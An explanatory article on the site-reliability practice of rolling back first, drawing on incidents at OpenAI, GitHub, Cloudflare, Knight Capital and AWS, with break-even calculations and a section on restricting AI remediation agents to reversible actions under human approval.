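# Rolling back first, and limiting remediation agents to reversible actions

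## What rolling back first means

Rolling back first means that when a change seems to have broken a live software service, its operators restore the last version that worked before they look for the cause. They apply this rule mostly to new releases, but it extends to settings and, with more difficulty, to stored data. The rule has recently gained a second use because some companies now let AI systems carry out repairs, and reversible actions seem safer to delegate to them than irreversible ones.

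### One bad release

On 14 May 2025 OpenAI released an update to its image generation software that introduced a new variable format. One service began using the format while its peers still expected the old one, so validation checks failed and some image requests returned HTTP 500, a server error. According to OpenAI's incident report (OpenAI, 2025), the first component went into production at 10:10 a.m., and engineers got an alert at 10:30 and began to investigate. At 10:45 they started rolling both components back to the previous stable release, and by 10:50 error rates were back to normal. The review of what had gone wrong began at 11:00.

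The events of this morning illustrate most of the subject's terms. Putting the new version into production was a deployment, and the disruption that followed was an incident. The return that began at 10:45 was a rollback to a known-good state, which is a version or configuration that has run in production without the present fault. The engineers could instead have made a forward fix, also known as rolling forward, by updating the other services to read the new format and releasing that update on top of the faulty change. Either is a mitigation if it reduces harm to users during the incident, even if nobody knows the cause.

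The alert came after twenty minutes, the decision to roll back took another fifteen, and the rollback took five. OpenAI noted that its dashboards grouped several routes together, which slowed the search for the failing endpoint. Rolling back first doesn't shorten the time before the alert, but it is meant to shorten the fifteen minutes between the alert and the decision.

### The rule as Google published it

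*Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) states the rule in a form that teams outside Google could adopt. A team that finds an error in its new release, or reasonably suspects one, rolls back first and investigates second. Hilton, an engineer at Google, wrote that "rollbacks are normal" there. Google's site reliability engineers, the staff responsible for keeping services up, had seen many outages start with a release, so they assumed any new release might contain a bug.

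The word "suspects" is important because proof takes time in an incident. Hilton also wrote that nobody treats a rollback request as an attack on the team or the code's author, and nobody demands a justification beyond a note of the problem seen. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, an appendix to its book on site reliability engineering, also recommends rolling back first when a rollout causes unexpected behaviour, on the grounds that this minimizes mean time to recovery. It treats configuration changes as no less risky than code changes.

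Hilton argues against the forward fix because a developer who writes a patch while users see errors and a manager stands at the desk will make mistakes in coding, testing or deployment. Google had seen hasty patches fail, or make things worse, "any number of times". Even a patch that works moves the service further from its known-good state, into a release that has skipped the usual testing. Hilton gave no counts, so the evidence here is the testimony of an experienced operator.

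He attached two conditions: a rollback must be easy to perform, and the team must trust it to be low-risk. That trust has to come from practice. A team that has not rolled back for a few weeks should do so deliberately while the current release is healthy, then roll forward again, so that it finds any problems with the process outside an incident.

Engineers will sometimes suspect the wrong change. On 6 August 2026, the code-hosting service GitHub had an outage of its automation product, Actions, that began with a routine deployment. Engineers rolled the deployment back and confirmed that its contents were not the cause (GitHub, 2026). Replacing running instances had briefly cut capacity at one site, and the remaining sites had no room for the extra traffic. Recovery required adding capacity and throttling input, and the incident lasted over ten hours. The rollback was still useful as a test,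 but a rollback also replaces instances, so it can make a capacity shortage worse.

Rolling back the change that triggered a fault does not always undo its effects. In an earlier case, on 23 April 2026, a new traffic-balancing mechanism caused some of GitHub's DNS servers, which translate service names into addresses, to start failing. The timing pointed to the right change, but GitHub (2026) said in its April report that a configuration rollback did not resolve the problem and that restarting the servers did.

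### Acting before the cause is known

Rollback is a generic mitigation, which Jennifer Mace, then a reliability engineer at Google, defined in *Generic mitigations* (2020) as an action that helps against a wide variety of outages. Most importantly, a responder can use one without fully understanding the outage. Mace had argued in a 2019 talk, *Reducing the Impact of Service Outages with Generic Mitigations*, that every service should have at least one or two of them.

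Her list begins with rollback and data rollback. Responders can also degrade a service, making it do less work per request so it stays up under load, or add capacity. They can block a harmful query or user, or drain traffic by sending it to another location. The last item is quarantine, which means isolating the one database row or stream of requests that triggers a bug so that it doesn't affect other users.

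The argument for building such tools is that mitigation is easier to speed up than diagnosis. Finding causes faster is very hard; Mace remarked that if engineers could easily find faults, they mostly would not have created them. But a button that drains a site can be built months before anyone needs it. She therefore proposed judging a team by its time to mitigate instead of its time to fix, because the most harmful part of an outage is the part users can see.

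A responder who acts before fully understanding a failure still has to know what kind of failure it is. In Mace's example, a responder drains one instance because a recent release triggered errors there, but the same errors appear half an hour later when the next instance upgrades. For a rollback, it is usually enough to know that something changed and the trouble began soon after, which may be why Mace thought rollback was probably the most common generic mitigation. She also warned that far too many teams believe their services have safe rollbacks and find out otherwise during an outage.

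Engineers should therefore choose how to undo a change before they make it. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends a "Big Red Button", a simple action that reverts whatever triggered the bad state, and advises engineers to identify it before they submit anything risky. It gives the example of an engineer who narrowly averted a major outage by unplugging a desktop computer before the change on it could spread.

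Amazon applies the same concern to design. One of its tenets is to avoid one-way doors, meaning choices that are hard to reverse or extend. Sandeep Pokkunuri, a principal engineer at Amazon Web Services, explained that before each deployment, the team verifies that it could roll back without causing errors for customers. This preparation supports Google's rule for responding to failures, because responders can trust a rollback to be low-risk only if someone has already made sure that it is.

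### Code, configuration and data

The word "rollback" covers the restoration of three different things, and they behave differently.

A code rollback puts an earlier version of a program back into service, as OpenAI did with its image pipeline. A configuration rollback restores a program's earlier settings without changing the program itself. On 17 June 2026, most of the leading chat models in Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, disappeared from its menus or returned an error when users selected them. In its June report, GitHub (2026) traced the problem to a configuration change that the production system treated as invalid. Engineers reverted the change, and the service reloaded its previous configuration. This restored the models without further work, 54 minutes after the problem began.

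Configuration is often quicker to restore than a program. *Managing Deployments in the Age of the Microservice* (Schaevitz, 2017) gives order-of-magnitude times for recovering from a bad change, based on Google's Gmail and Calendar: about a day for client software, about an hour for a server program or a static configuration file, and minutes for dynamic configuration. A server program can take less than an hour to restore, as OpenAI's five-minute recovery shows.

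In both cases the deployment system must also stop offering the bad version. In another incident at OpenAI, engineers restored service by rolling back an incompatible routing configuration. A bug then kept the deployment system from properly blocking the bad configuration, so an automated deployment applied it again and users lost service a second time.

A data rollback returns stored information to an earlier point. When GitHub's code search failed on 1 April 2026, engineers reset the search index to a moment before the disruption. Until re-indexing caught up that night, search results did not reflect changes users had made to their repositories since about 07:00 UTC. Nothing was lost, because GitHub builds the index from the repositories and could rebuild it. In a Google Maps incident, only the data was at fault. Barroso (2026), in *CAST Analysis of a Google Maps Incident*, described a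 dataset of US city names that passed its evaluation and went live with errors. Users reported misnamed cities, and the response included rolling back the dataset.

Operators keep copies of each program version and settings file, so they can roll back code or configuration by swapping in an earlier copy. This changes what the program writes next, but leaves in place the data it has already accumulated from user input and its own computations.

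On 23 April 2026, a faulty update to GitHub's merge queue, a feature that combines approved code changes into a project's main branch in groups, caused certain grouped merges to silently undo changes that other people had merged earlier. According to *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026), the log on GitHub's status page, engineers were reverting the update by 19:58 UTC and the feature was working normally at 20:47, but users may have made wrong merges at any time since 16:05. Reverting the update stopped new damage but did not repair the main branches that were already wrong. In *An update on GitHub availability* (2026), GitHub later counted 658 affected repositories and 2,092 affected change requests, and said that although every commit still existed, it could not safely repair every repository automatically. Rolling back the data would have been a poor remedy, because resetting a branch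 to its state at 16:05 would also have removed any sound work people had added since.

Data can make even a code rollback unsafe. In Pokkunuri's example, a new version starts compressing the files it saves. The old version cannot read compressed files, so rolling back after any have been saved would break the service in a new way. Amazon avoids this by splitting such a change into two deployments, each safe to roll back.

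### Actions that one can and cannot take back

A remediation action is any change someone makes to a live system to end an incident. Rollbacks, restarts and traffic shifts are all examples, and they differ in how fully they can be undone.

An action is reversible if whoever took it can restore the prior state exactly. For example, an operator who removes a server from a load balancer can add it back with the same settings. An action is compensable if nobody can undo it exactly, but a second action can offset its effects enough that people accept the remaining difference. An operator who emails customers a false outage notice can send a correction, although the customers will already have read the first message. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo it or acceptably offset its effects, as when someone erases the only copy of a customer database.

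*Task-State Governance* (2026) makes much the same division for AI agents that operate graphical programs, while *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes. Reversibility also depends on time. If a complete backup of the erased database exists, the deletion is reversible until the backup expires, and this period is the undo window.

By these definitions, a code rollback is normally reversible because the newer release is still available to redeploy, and Hilton's practice drill depends on being able to do that. A data rollback may not be reversible, because it discards everything written after the chosen point unless somebody saves it first.

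### Why the rule matters for remediation agents

A remediation agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out remediation actions. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes one that Google uses, called AI Operator. When it receives an alert, it runs several investigations in parallel, identifies a probable cause and selects a mitigation. A human engineer must approve the choice for critical operations, but the agent acts without approval in minor incidents. It then waits for a set period and investigates again if the incident continues. In a shorter article, Malesevic and Heiser, two of the same engineers, also write that Google's agents mitigate some incidents autonomously.

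Such an agent can be wrong about the cause, and the white paper includes a run in which AI Operator was wrong and failed to mitigate. A rule that requires only reasonable suspicion suits such an agent, provided that a mistaken action is easy to undo. Generic mitigations also suit it, because there are only a few to choose from. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a simulated outage in which a model chooses from a fixed set of mitigations, such as draining, rollback, restart and added capacity. Each tool is labeled with its potential impact, such as safe, reversible or destructive, and a human confirms the step.

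Hilton's two conditions are harder to meet here than the menu suggests. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect AI-written code to multiply the number of changes, so rolling back to the last good version may also remove dozens of later ones, including security patches. A fixed label also cannot reflect the state of the system when an action is taken. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas note that rolling back a program may generally be safe, but not while the service is receiving a configuration push.

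## Choosing between a rollback and a forward fix

A rollback that would have been safe an hour ago can be unsafe now, so responders have to decide again in each incident. A workable order is to find what changed, check that a rollback is safe, roll back, verify that users have recovered, and only then diagnose.

### The order of the decision

Responders usually look for what changed by comparing the time the errors began with a list of recent deployments, configuration changes and infrastructure work. The timing is less clear when a new release fails on only a few requests. Hilton gives the example of a bug that affects only users with an apostrophe in their name. Such a bug may not show in a service's overall error rate until most of its instances run the new version. He suggests breaking down errors and response times by release version. If the errors come only from instances on the new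 release, responders can suspect that release before reading its code.

Next they check whether the old version can still run. It may be unable to read data the new version has written, especially after a schema change, and other services may already rely on something only the new version offers. Some machines may be unable to receive the rollback, as happened when CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 left Windows computers unable to start. There must also be a version to return to. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, automatic rollback in its deployment tool CodePipeline can restore only releases that succeed after a team turns the feature on. If the next release is bad, the tool has nothing to restore.

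If the check finds no obstacle, the team rolls back without waiting for proof, as AWS advises its customers to do. CodePipeline rolls back automatically only when the deployment fails. If a release installs cleanly and then produces errors, a person has to start the rollback.

Responders verify a rollback by checking what users experience, because a deployment tool can report success while the service is still failing. They also have to allow for known delays, such as the minutes other computers take to discard an outdated address.

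A team loses little evidence by leaving the diagnosis until last if it keeps its logs and a record of the failed release. The rollback can also help with the diagnosis. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how engineers respond to software incidents, describes responders who later wished they had rolled a change back because it "would have fixed it and given information about root cause."

### A break-even calculation

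A small calculation with invented numbers shows when this order pays. Suppose a rollback takes r = 10 minutes, including verification, and ends the incident with probability p = 0.7. A forward fix takes F = 60 minutes and, for now, always works. A team that rolls back first always spends the ten minutes, and in 30% of cases it then spends another sixty on the fix. Its average outage, counted from the moment of decision, is

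r + (1 − p)F = 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 28 minutes,

against 60 minutes for a team that goes straight to the fix. Rolling back first is quicker whenever r + (1 − p)F is less than F, which simplifies to p > r/F. Here the threshold is 10/60, or about 17%. Responders therefore don't need to think that the suspected change is probably to blame. One chance in five would be enough, which is why Hilton can ask for no more than reasonable suspicion.

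The threshold is so low because a failed rollback wastes only ten minutes. Now suppose that a failed rollback also does damage equivalent to h = 120 more minutes of outage, perhaps because the old version mishandles new data. The average becomes

r + (1 − p)(F + h) = 10 + 0.3 × 180 = 64 minutes,

and the forward fix, at 60, is now the better choice. The condition for rolling back first becomes p > (r + h)/(F + h), which is 130/180, or about 72%. A hunch no longer suffices. With p at 0.7, the balance tips once the added harm exceeds about 107 minutes.

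This is why it helps to check that a rollback is safe before starting it. If a five-minute check could reliably identify the cases in which a rollback would fail, the team would roll back in 70% of cases and go straight to the fix in the other 30%, for an average of 5 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 30 minutes. No real check is that reliable, but a considerably worse one would still be worthwhile, since a perfect check would be worth making even if it took half an hour.

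The assumption that forward fixes always work favors them. If only half of all hurried patches succeed, and the team keeps trying until one does, the average forward fix takes 120 minutes. Rolling back first is then better again, at an average of 82 minutes, even counting the 120 minutes of harm from a failed rollback. A team could also start writing the fix while the rollback runs. In the original example, this only lowers the average from 28 minutes to 25, and it means calling in developers for every incident, including the 70% that the rollback would have ended.

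### How often a rollback ends an incident

Teams rarely know their own p. The best-known evidence comes from Microsoft. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) uses postmortems, the reports written after an incident, to study 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams, a large cloud service for workplace chat and meetings. It classifies why each incident happened, how engineers ended it and what delayed them. Satarin (2023) summarised the figures in a talk of the same name.

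| How the incident ended | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Rollback | 22.4% |
| Infrastructure change, such as added capacity or traffic failover | 21.1% |
| External fix | 15.8% |
| Configuration fix | 13.2% |
| Ad hoc fix | 11.8% |
| Code fix | 7.9% |
| Transient fault | 7.9% |

Rollback was the most common remedy, but it ended fewer than one in four incidents. New code and configuration fixes together ended 21.1%, almost as many as rollback.

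We can't take p to be 0.22, because many of the incidents offered nothing to roll back. Failures in dependencies, infrastructure, networks and authentication caused nearly half of them. Bugs in code or configuration and errors in deployment caused the other 52.7%. If every rollback in the sample ended an incident in this second group, rollbacks ended about two in five of the group. Even that figure is not a success rate, because it counts incidents in which nobody tried a rollback. Each incident is also recorded with only one remedy, so a rollback that failed before something else worked would not appear. Still, two in five is far above the 17% threshold for the harmless case and far below the 72% threshold for the harmful one. On these numbers, a team has good reason to roll back first by default, but not to skip the safety check.

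Rollback suits configuration bugs particularly well. Engineers ended 47% of the incidents caused by configuration bugs with a rollback and 21% with a configuration fix. These percentages are based on few cases, since configuration bugs caused only 19 of the 152 incidents (12.5%). Nine of those ended with a rollback and four with a configuration fix.

Ghosh and colleagues also found that manual fixes to code and configuration took significantly longer to end an incident than rollbacks did. The comparison probably overstates rollback's advantage somewhat, because engineers tend to roll back when a recent change is an obvious suspect, and such incidents would have been easier to resolve by any method. In 30% of incidents, poor documentation, poor procedures or manual deployment steps led to delays after the cause was clear. A team can remove these delays in advance, which lowers r.

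The sample is limited to severe incidents in one product, and the researchers left out about 35% of incidents because they lacked a complete postmortem. Microsoft also already had tools that handled many kinds of fault before they became incidents.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that rollback ended a smaller share of incidents, 15.2%: 8.9% by returning to earlier code or libraries and 6.3% by returning to earlier configuration. In one case, engineers moved users in certain regions back to the previous version of the code that ran models, because the code for customising those models had become incompatible with it. Configuration fixes ended another 13.0% of incidents, often by disabling a feature or raising a limit such as a timeout. The share ended by rollback also depends on how many incidents began with a change, so the drop from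 22.4% to 15.2% does not necessarily mean that rollback works less well on AI services.

A count across several companies would help to separate the two. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) provides the material for one, with 950 public incident reports from Atlassian, Google Cloud, GitHub, Azure and Google Workspace, and 832 mitigation strategies. To estimate p from these reports, researchers would need to record failed rollbacks as well as successful ones.

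### The case for fixing forward

Software engineer Dan McKinley criticizes rollbacks in *You can't have a rollback button*, arguing that a web application does not really have versions, only a current state. That state consists of its code, databases, caches, users' browsers and other running copies of itself, and an operator can restore only the code.

McKinley demonstrates this with a few lines of code. A program reads the number 1 from a cache, which stores copies of data to save trips to the database. A bad release writes the letter x where the number belongs, and the program crashes when it tries to convert x into a number. The operator restores the first version, which reads the same x and crashes too. McKinley fixes forward with new code that catches the error, fetches the correct value from the database and continues. The operator could delete the bad entry in this small example,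 but a real release may leave bad values in many places. McKinley admits he has done similar damage many times in his career.

He also thinks developers will take more foolish risks if they believe the button can quickly reverse a mistake, and that panicking responders will press it carelessly. Like Hilton, he offers no measurements.

McKinley instead recommends making every change small enough to correct by itself. Developers deploy new code behind a feature flag, a setting that keeps the code inactive until someone turns it on. They turn it on gradually, because breaking 1% of requests is much better than breaking all of them, and they can turn it off again. To remove a change, they revert only that code and ship a new release. He would return to a complete earlier deployment only as a last resort, because nobody can reason through the effects of withdrawing many changes at once.

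Much of this is compatible with rolling back first. Turning off a flag is a configuration rollback, and it restores behaviour that has already worked in production. Reverting one small change in a new release is formally a forward fix, but it also restores old code instead of relying on newly written code. The real disagreement between McKinley and Google is about rolling back a whole release. *Failures and Fixes* gives McKinley some support, since it describes rollback as a blunt tool that may remove more than the defect. An engineer in that study considered one deployment "safe and easy to rollback" because it contained a single change, and expected more difficulty if it had contained many others. Small releases therefore make both rollbacks and forward fixes easier.

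Google's reply comes from Hilton, who objects to hurried patches, especially for bugs that users can see or that cause serious trouble internally, such as doubling the cost of every query. That leaves some room for forward fixes to minor bugs and for McKinley's method at its best, where someone switches off the broken feature first so that the developers can write their fix in relative calm.

Fixing forward becomes harder as a service grows. An engineer who writes the newsletter Wednesday Wisdom describes a large website whose staff had always fixed forward. Complex builds at such sites can take over an hour and deployments several hours or even days, so each attempted fix keeps users waiting. Before the site moved to a new platform, more than a dozen people gathered in a room at 9 a.m. on deployment day and typically worked well into the evening. One week the engineer traced a rise in errors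 to a few lines of code, but the fix wasn't obvious and the developers who knew those lines were asleep nine time zones away, so he rolled back a release for the first time in the site's roughly ten years.

His colleagues were outraged because the release contained work by many engineers, who all now had to wait a week for their changes to go live. Vice presidents got involved, and another team offered to make an extra release. In time, rollback became the site's default. The break-even calculation leaves out the harm from delaying other changes, which grows with every change in the release. But that harm is a stronger argument for releasing more often than for leaving a site broken while its developers sleep.

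The choice therefore depends a good deal on how a team works. If a flag isolates the faulty feature, turning the feature off is better than a full rollback or a patch. If there is no flag and building a release takes hours, the team should roll back the whole release. But once bad data has spread beyond the code, as in McKinley's cache, someone will have to clean it up or write code that tolerates it.

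### When nobody knows what to undo

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had what it called its worst outage since 2019. Engineers ended most of the outage by restoring an old file, but they took more than two hours to find out which file to restore.

Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. After the change, a routine query returned duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file used to recognise bots. The software that reads this file on Cloudflare's servers had a limit of 200 entries, well above the about 60 normally used. When the file exceeded the limit, the software failed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

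The errors began at 11:28 but were intermittent. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only if it ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions. Good and bad files went out in turn, so the network recovered and then failed again. This is unusual for an internal fault, so engineers suspected an attack. They grew more suspicious because Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely outside the company's network, happened to go down at the same time.

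Until 13:05 the team focused on symptoms in a storage service, where it tried measures such as limiting accounts. By 13:37, 129 minutes after the first errors, it was confident that the bot file had triggered the incident. Several groups then worked on different repairs, and restoring an earlier version of the file was the fastest. At 14:24 engineers stopped the automatic production of new files and confirmed that the old one worked. By 14:30 they had distributed it worldwide and most services were operating correctly.

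Searching for a recent release, the usual approach, would not have found this fault quickly, because the failing software had not changed. The change that mattered was to a permission in a different system. A forward fix would have been no quicker, because its author would also have needed to know what was wrong. When the cause is unclear, responders gain more from generic mitigations. At 13:05, half an hour before it settled on the file as the cause, Cloudflare moved two affected services to an earlier version of its traffic-handling software. That version had the same fault but with milder effects, so the move reduced the harm.

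For the final repair, the engineers also had to stop the query before restoring the file. Otherwise, the next bad file could have replaced the restored one within minutes.

### When the old version is dangerous

A rollback at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, spread a problem from one server to eight, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). This was a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

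Knight had written new code for its order router, a system that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to trading venues. The code reused a flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never removed it from the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped the function once an order was complete, and nobody tested the function again. In the days before 1 August 2012, a technician installed the new code on seven of the eight servers but not on the eighth. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

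When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the same flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Engineers tried to find the source while trading continued. In one attempt, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had the old code and incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started there too.

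The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million. The SEC found that the rollback made matters worse but did not estimate how much it added to the loss.

The old version had been harmless for years because no order activated Power Peg. Once the flag had a new purpose, that record no longer showed that the version was safe. A known-good state includes the inputs that a version used to receive, but Knight had restored the code without withdrawing the flagged orders. Hilton's advice to compare errors by version would have helped, since the failing server was the one without the new release. Staff had also received an earlier warning. From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

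A forward fix to the eighth server might have worked, but Knight would first have had to identify that server while losses mounted by the second. Stopping trading would have been safer. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, and Knight had given them none. In the calculation, h was so large that no plausible p could have justified an unchecked rollback on a live system.

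### When the failure outlasts its trigger

Sometimes a service stays down even after responders find the change that triggered an outage and safely undo it. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes a class of failures that behave this way. A trigger, such as a bad deployment or a surge in traffic, briefly overloads a system. The overload then creates extra work, which keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone.

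*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) describes a simple system at risk, in which a database can answer 300 requests per second and a cache handles 90% of requests. The service can accept 3,000 requests per second because only 300 reach the database. Suppose a bad release empties the cache. All 3,000 requests per second now go to the database, and most time out. Few answers get stored in the cache, and users' programs retry, which adds to the load. Rolling back the release does not refill the cache. Operators have to turn away most of the traffic until the database can keep up, let the cache fill, and then readmit users gradually.

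Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that were definitely or plausibly metastable, then added one from inside Twitter. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. Engineers' errors, such as faulty deployments and undetected bugs, were among the triggers in about 45% of the public cases, so responders will often have a triggering change to roll back. Automatic retries sustained more than half of the failures. The outages typically lasted hours, and one lasted more than three days.

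Operators reduced the load directly in over 55% of the cases. Configuration rollbacks appear in three of the 21 cases, each time alongside other measures such as restarts or a change of policy. These proportions should be treated with some caution, because the researchers used heavy load reduction as one of the signs to identify metastable failures. Whatever the exact proportions, removing the trigger will not end the failure as long as the extra work exceeds what the system can process.

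The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 followed the same pattern, although it did not start with a release. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a fault in the automation that maintains DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, triggered the outage. A delayed process overwrote a current plan with a much older one, which a clean-up process then deleted. This left the database with no addresses at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and the automation could not repair the record. Engineers had restored the DNS information by 2:25 a.m., and customers could reconnect as outdated records expired over the next fifteen minutes.

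Launching new virtual servers was still impossible. The system that manages AWS's physical machines holds a temporary lease on each one and has to renew it every few minutes. During the DNS failure it could not renew the leases, and they gradually ran out. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them across the whole fleet at once. There were so many that it entered what AWS calls congestive collapse, in which renewals timed out before they could finish and each timeout added more work to the queue.

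Engineers had no recovery procedure and tried several measures. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting incoming work and restarting selected management hosts, which cleared the queues. All leases were back by 5:28 a.m. A backlog of network configuration then delayed connections for new servers, and the service fully recovered at 1:50 p.m. The original fault lasted a little over two and a half hours, but it affected new servers for more than eleven hours after it was repaired.

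Operators can prepare for this. AWS said it would build tests of the lease recovery process and improve how its systems limit work when queues grow. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining queueing models, simulations and emulated services to predict the conditions that make a service vulnerable. Without such work, responders will probably discover what is sustaining the failure only when a correct repair doesn't help.

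### When to stop rolling back

Responders should decide before starting a rollback how long it needs to take effect. If users still see as many errors as before once that time has passed and the old version is running everywhere, the rollback has failed and repeating it will not help.

If the first rollback fails, responders should go back another version only when they have specific evidence against the older change. Suppose that the 30% chance of failure in the earlier example consists of a 10% chance that an older change is at fault and a 20% chance that no rollback will help. After the first rollback fails, a second has a one-in-three chance of success. That is above the 17% threshold that applies if a failure would be harmless, but far below the 72% needed if a failure could add two more hours of delay. The second rollback also removes more changes, and its safety is harder to check.

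The team should react faster if errors rise after a rollback. If machines begin to fail just as they receive the old version, the team should halt the rollback at once. If the system is spending money or altering records, the team should disconnect it before investigating. Errors on machines that never ran the new release are an equally strong sign, because they mean the release cannot be the whole cause.

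When the service recovers and fails again at regular intervals, responders should look for an automatic process that keeps reintroducing the fault, and stop it before they restore anything. If the old version fails repeatedly on the same records, the bad release has probably left damaged data, and the team needs to repair the data or ship a forward fix.

If queues, timeouts and retries keep growing after the trigger is gone, the failure is probably sustaining itself. At that stage the team should cut the incoming load until the backlog shrinks, then restore traffic in steps, without changing the code.

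## Preparing code and schema changes so that they can be rolled back

How developers introduce a change largely determines whether the old version can still run during an incident. If they planned the change so that the previous version keeps working, the team can roll back as soon as it suspects the change. Otherwise, the team may learn during an outage that it can only fix forward.

### Why an old version can fail on what a new one has written

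Most large services run on many servers, and operators upgrade a few at a time, in a rolling update, so that the others can keep answering requests. Old and new versions therefore run side by side for a while, exchanging messages and sharing stored data, and they do so again during a rollback. Amazon found that the most common obstacle to a rollback was a change to a protocol, meaning any format or timing that programs rely on when they exchange data.

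The new version described earlier, which compresses its files, makes such a change. If the servers share their files, problems start even before a rollback, because servers that haven't yet been upgraded can't read the files that upgraded ones have saved.

A timing change can cause similar trouble without altering any stored data. In another of Amazon's examples, two servers send each other a short signal, called a heartbeat, every five seconds to show that they are running. A server that receives no heartbeat in that time treats the other as failed and closes the connection. A developer then lengthens the interval to 10 seconds, which looks harmless. Once the first server gets the new version, the old servers connected to it wait five seconds, receive nothing and disconnect. In a large fleet this can break many connections, and a rollback also leaves both versions running together for a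 time. Amazon considers such faults hard to find by reading code or design documents.

### Splitting one change into two deployments

Amazon's remedy is two-phase deployment, in which servers become able to read a new format before they start writing it. Suppose a service stores its data as XML and the team wants to switch to JSON. Version 1 reads and writes XML. In the first phase, Prepare, the team deploys version 2, which reads both formats but still writes XML. In the second phase, Activate, it deploys version 3, which reads both and writes JSON.

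The team can roll back either deployment. During Prepare, all stored data is still XML, so a server can safely return to version 1. During Activate, some data becomes JSON, but version 2 can read it, so a server can return to version 2. The heartbeat change works the same way. In Prepare, every server starts to tolerate a 10-second gap but keeps sending heartbeats every five seconds. In Activate, servers start sending them every 10 seconds, and no server disconnects because all of them already tolerate the longer gap.

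However, the team can't roll back both phases. Version 1 can't read JSON, so returning to it is unsafe once a version 3 server has saved something. Amazon therefore leaves a bake period between the phases, usually a few days, to make sure that it won't need to return to version 1. If a team skipped the wait and then found a serious fault in version 2, it would have no safe version to return to.

Two-phase deployment also fails if the Prepare phase misses a server. Many deployment tools can report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy, even if one never received version 2. That server will fail whenever it encounters JSON. If it is one of 200 servers sharing traffic evenly, it handles only 0.5% of requests, perhaps too few to trigger an alert. When Pokkunuri coordinated a protocol change across several services of Amazon's DynamoDB database, he confirmed at the end of each phase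 that the deployment had succeeded on every server. Knight Capital had no such check, and its technician missed one of eight servers.

Version 3 must still be able to read XML until the team has rewritten every old object as JSON, a process called backfilling. Amazon stores a format version number with its data and finds it helpful to record which versions its servers read and write. From this record, a team can see whether any JSON exists yet, and so whether it is still safe to roll back to version 1. Later, the team can check whether servers still encounter XML.

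Some changes don't need two deployments. Where feasible, Amazon's programs keep fields they don't recognise when they update a record. If a new version adds a preferred language to each customer record, an old server that updates the customer's phone number will leave the language in place.

### A release without features

Google applies the same idea to databases. A schema defines a database's tables, their columns and the type of data each column accepts. If a team releases a new version of a program, upgrades the schema and then finds a bug in the program, rolling back the program leaves the old version running on a schema that nobody has tested it with.

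To avoid this, Hilton recommends a feature-free release. Developers build v+1, which is identical to version v except that it can safely handle the new schema. The features that use the new schema go into v+2. The team releases v+1, upgrades the schema and then releases v+2. If v+2 has a bug, the team rolls back to v+1 without changing the schema.

Version v+1 has the same role as Amazon's Prepare release, and a similar limit. Once the schema has changed, v is no longer a tested rollback target, so the team should look for faults in v+1 before upgrading the schema. Releasing v+1 should be low-risk, since it contains almost nothing new.

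A rollback by another team can cause the same problem. A service that depends on a feature added in release r+1 of a second service will break if the second service's owners roll back to r. Hilton suggests assuming that any service might roll back by one version. The first team would then wait until the second service reaches r+2 before relying on the feature, because a one-version rollback would still leave r+1 in place.

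### Testing the way back

Amazon reviews changes for rollback safety and also runs an upgrade-downgrade test in an environment that resembles production, with simulated traffic that creates and reads records in quick succession. Engineers first deploy the change to about half the servers, so that both versions run together. They then complete the deployment and roll it back by the same steps until every server runs the old version. Each stage lasts long enough for every type of request, background workflow and batch job to run at least once. The change passes if no errors or unexpected behaviour appear at any stage. The last stage would expose the compression fault, because by then the old version has to read files that the new one saved.

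Amazon's engineers have drawn wrong conclusions from tests in which two versions of a service never ran at the same time. In one case, each service had only one test server. In another, there were several servers, but engineers upgraded them all at once to save time. Amazon now tests each service on several servers, with the same deployment settings as in production.

The order of deployment also matters when one service writes data that another reads. Amazon generally upgrades the readers first, so that they can handle the new format before it appears. When rolling back, it starts with the writers, so that they stop producing the new format before the readers lose the ability to read it.

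*Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examines how often such faults occur and what they do. It analyses 123 failures from the public bug trackers of eight widely used open-source systems, including the database Cassandra and the file system HDFS. It includes only failures that occur during an upgrade, so it leaves out bugs that a fresh installation of the new version would also have.

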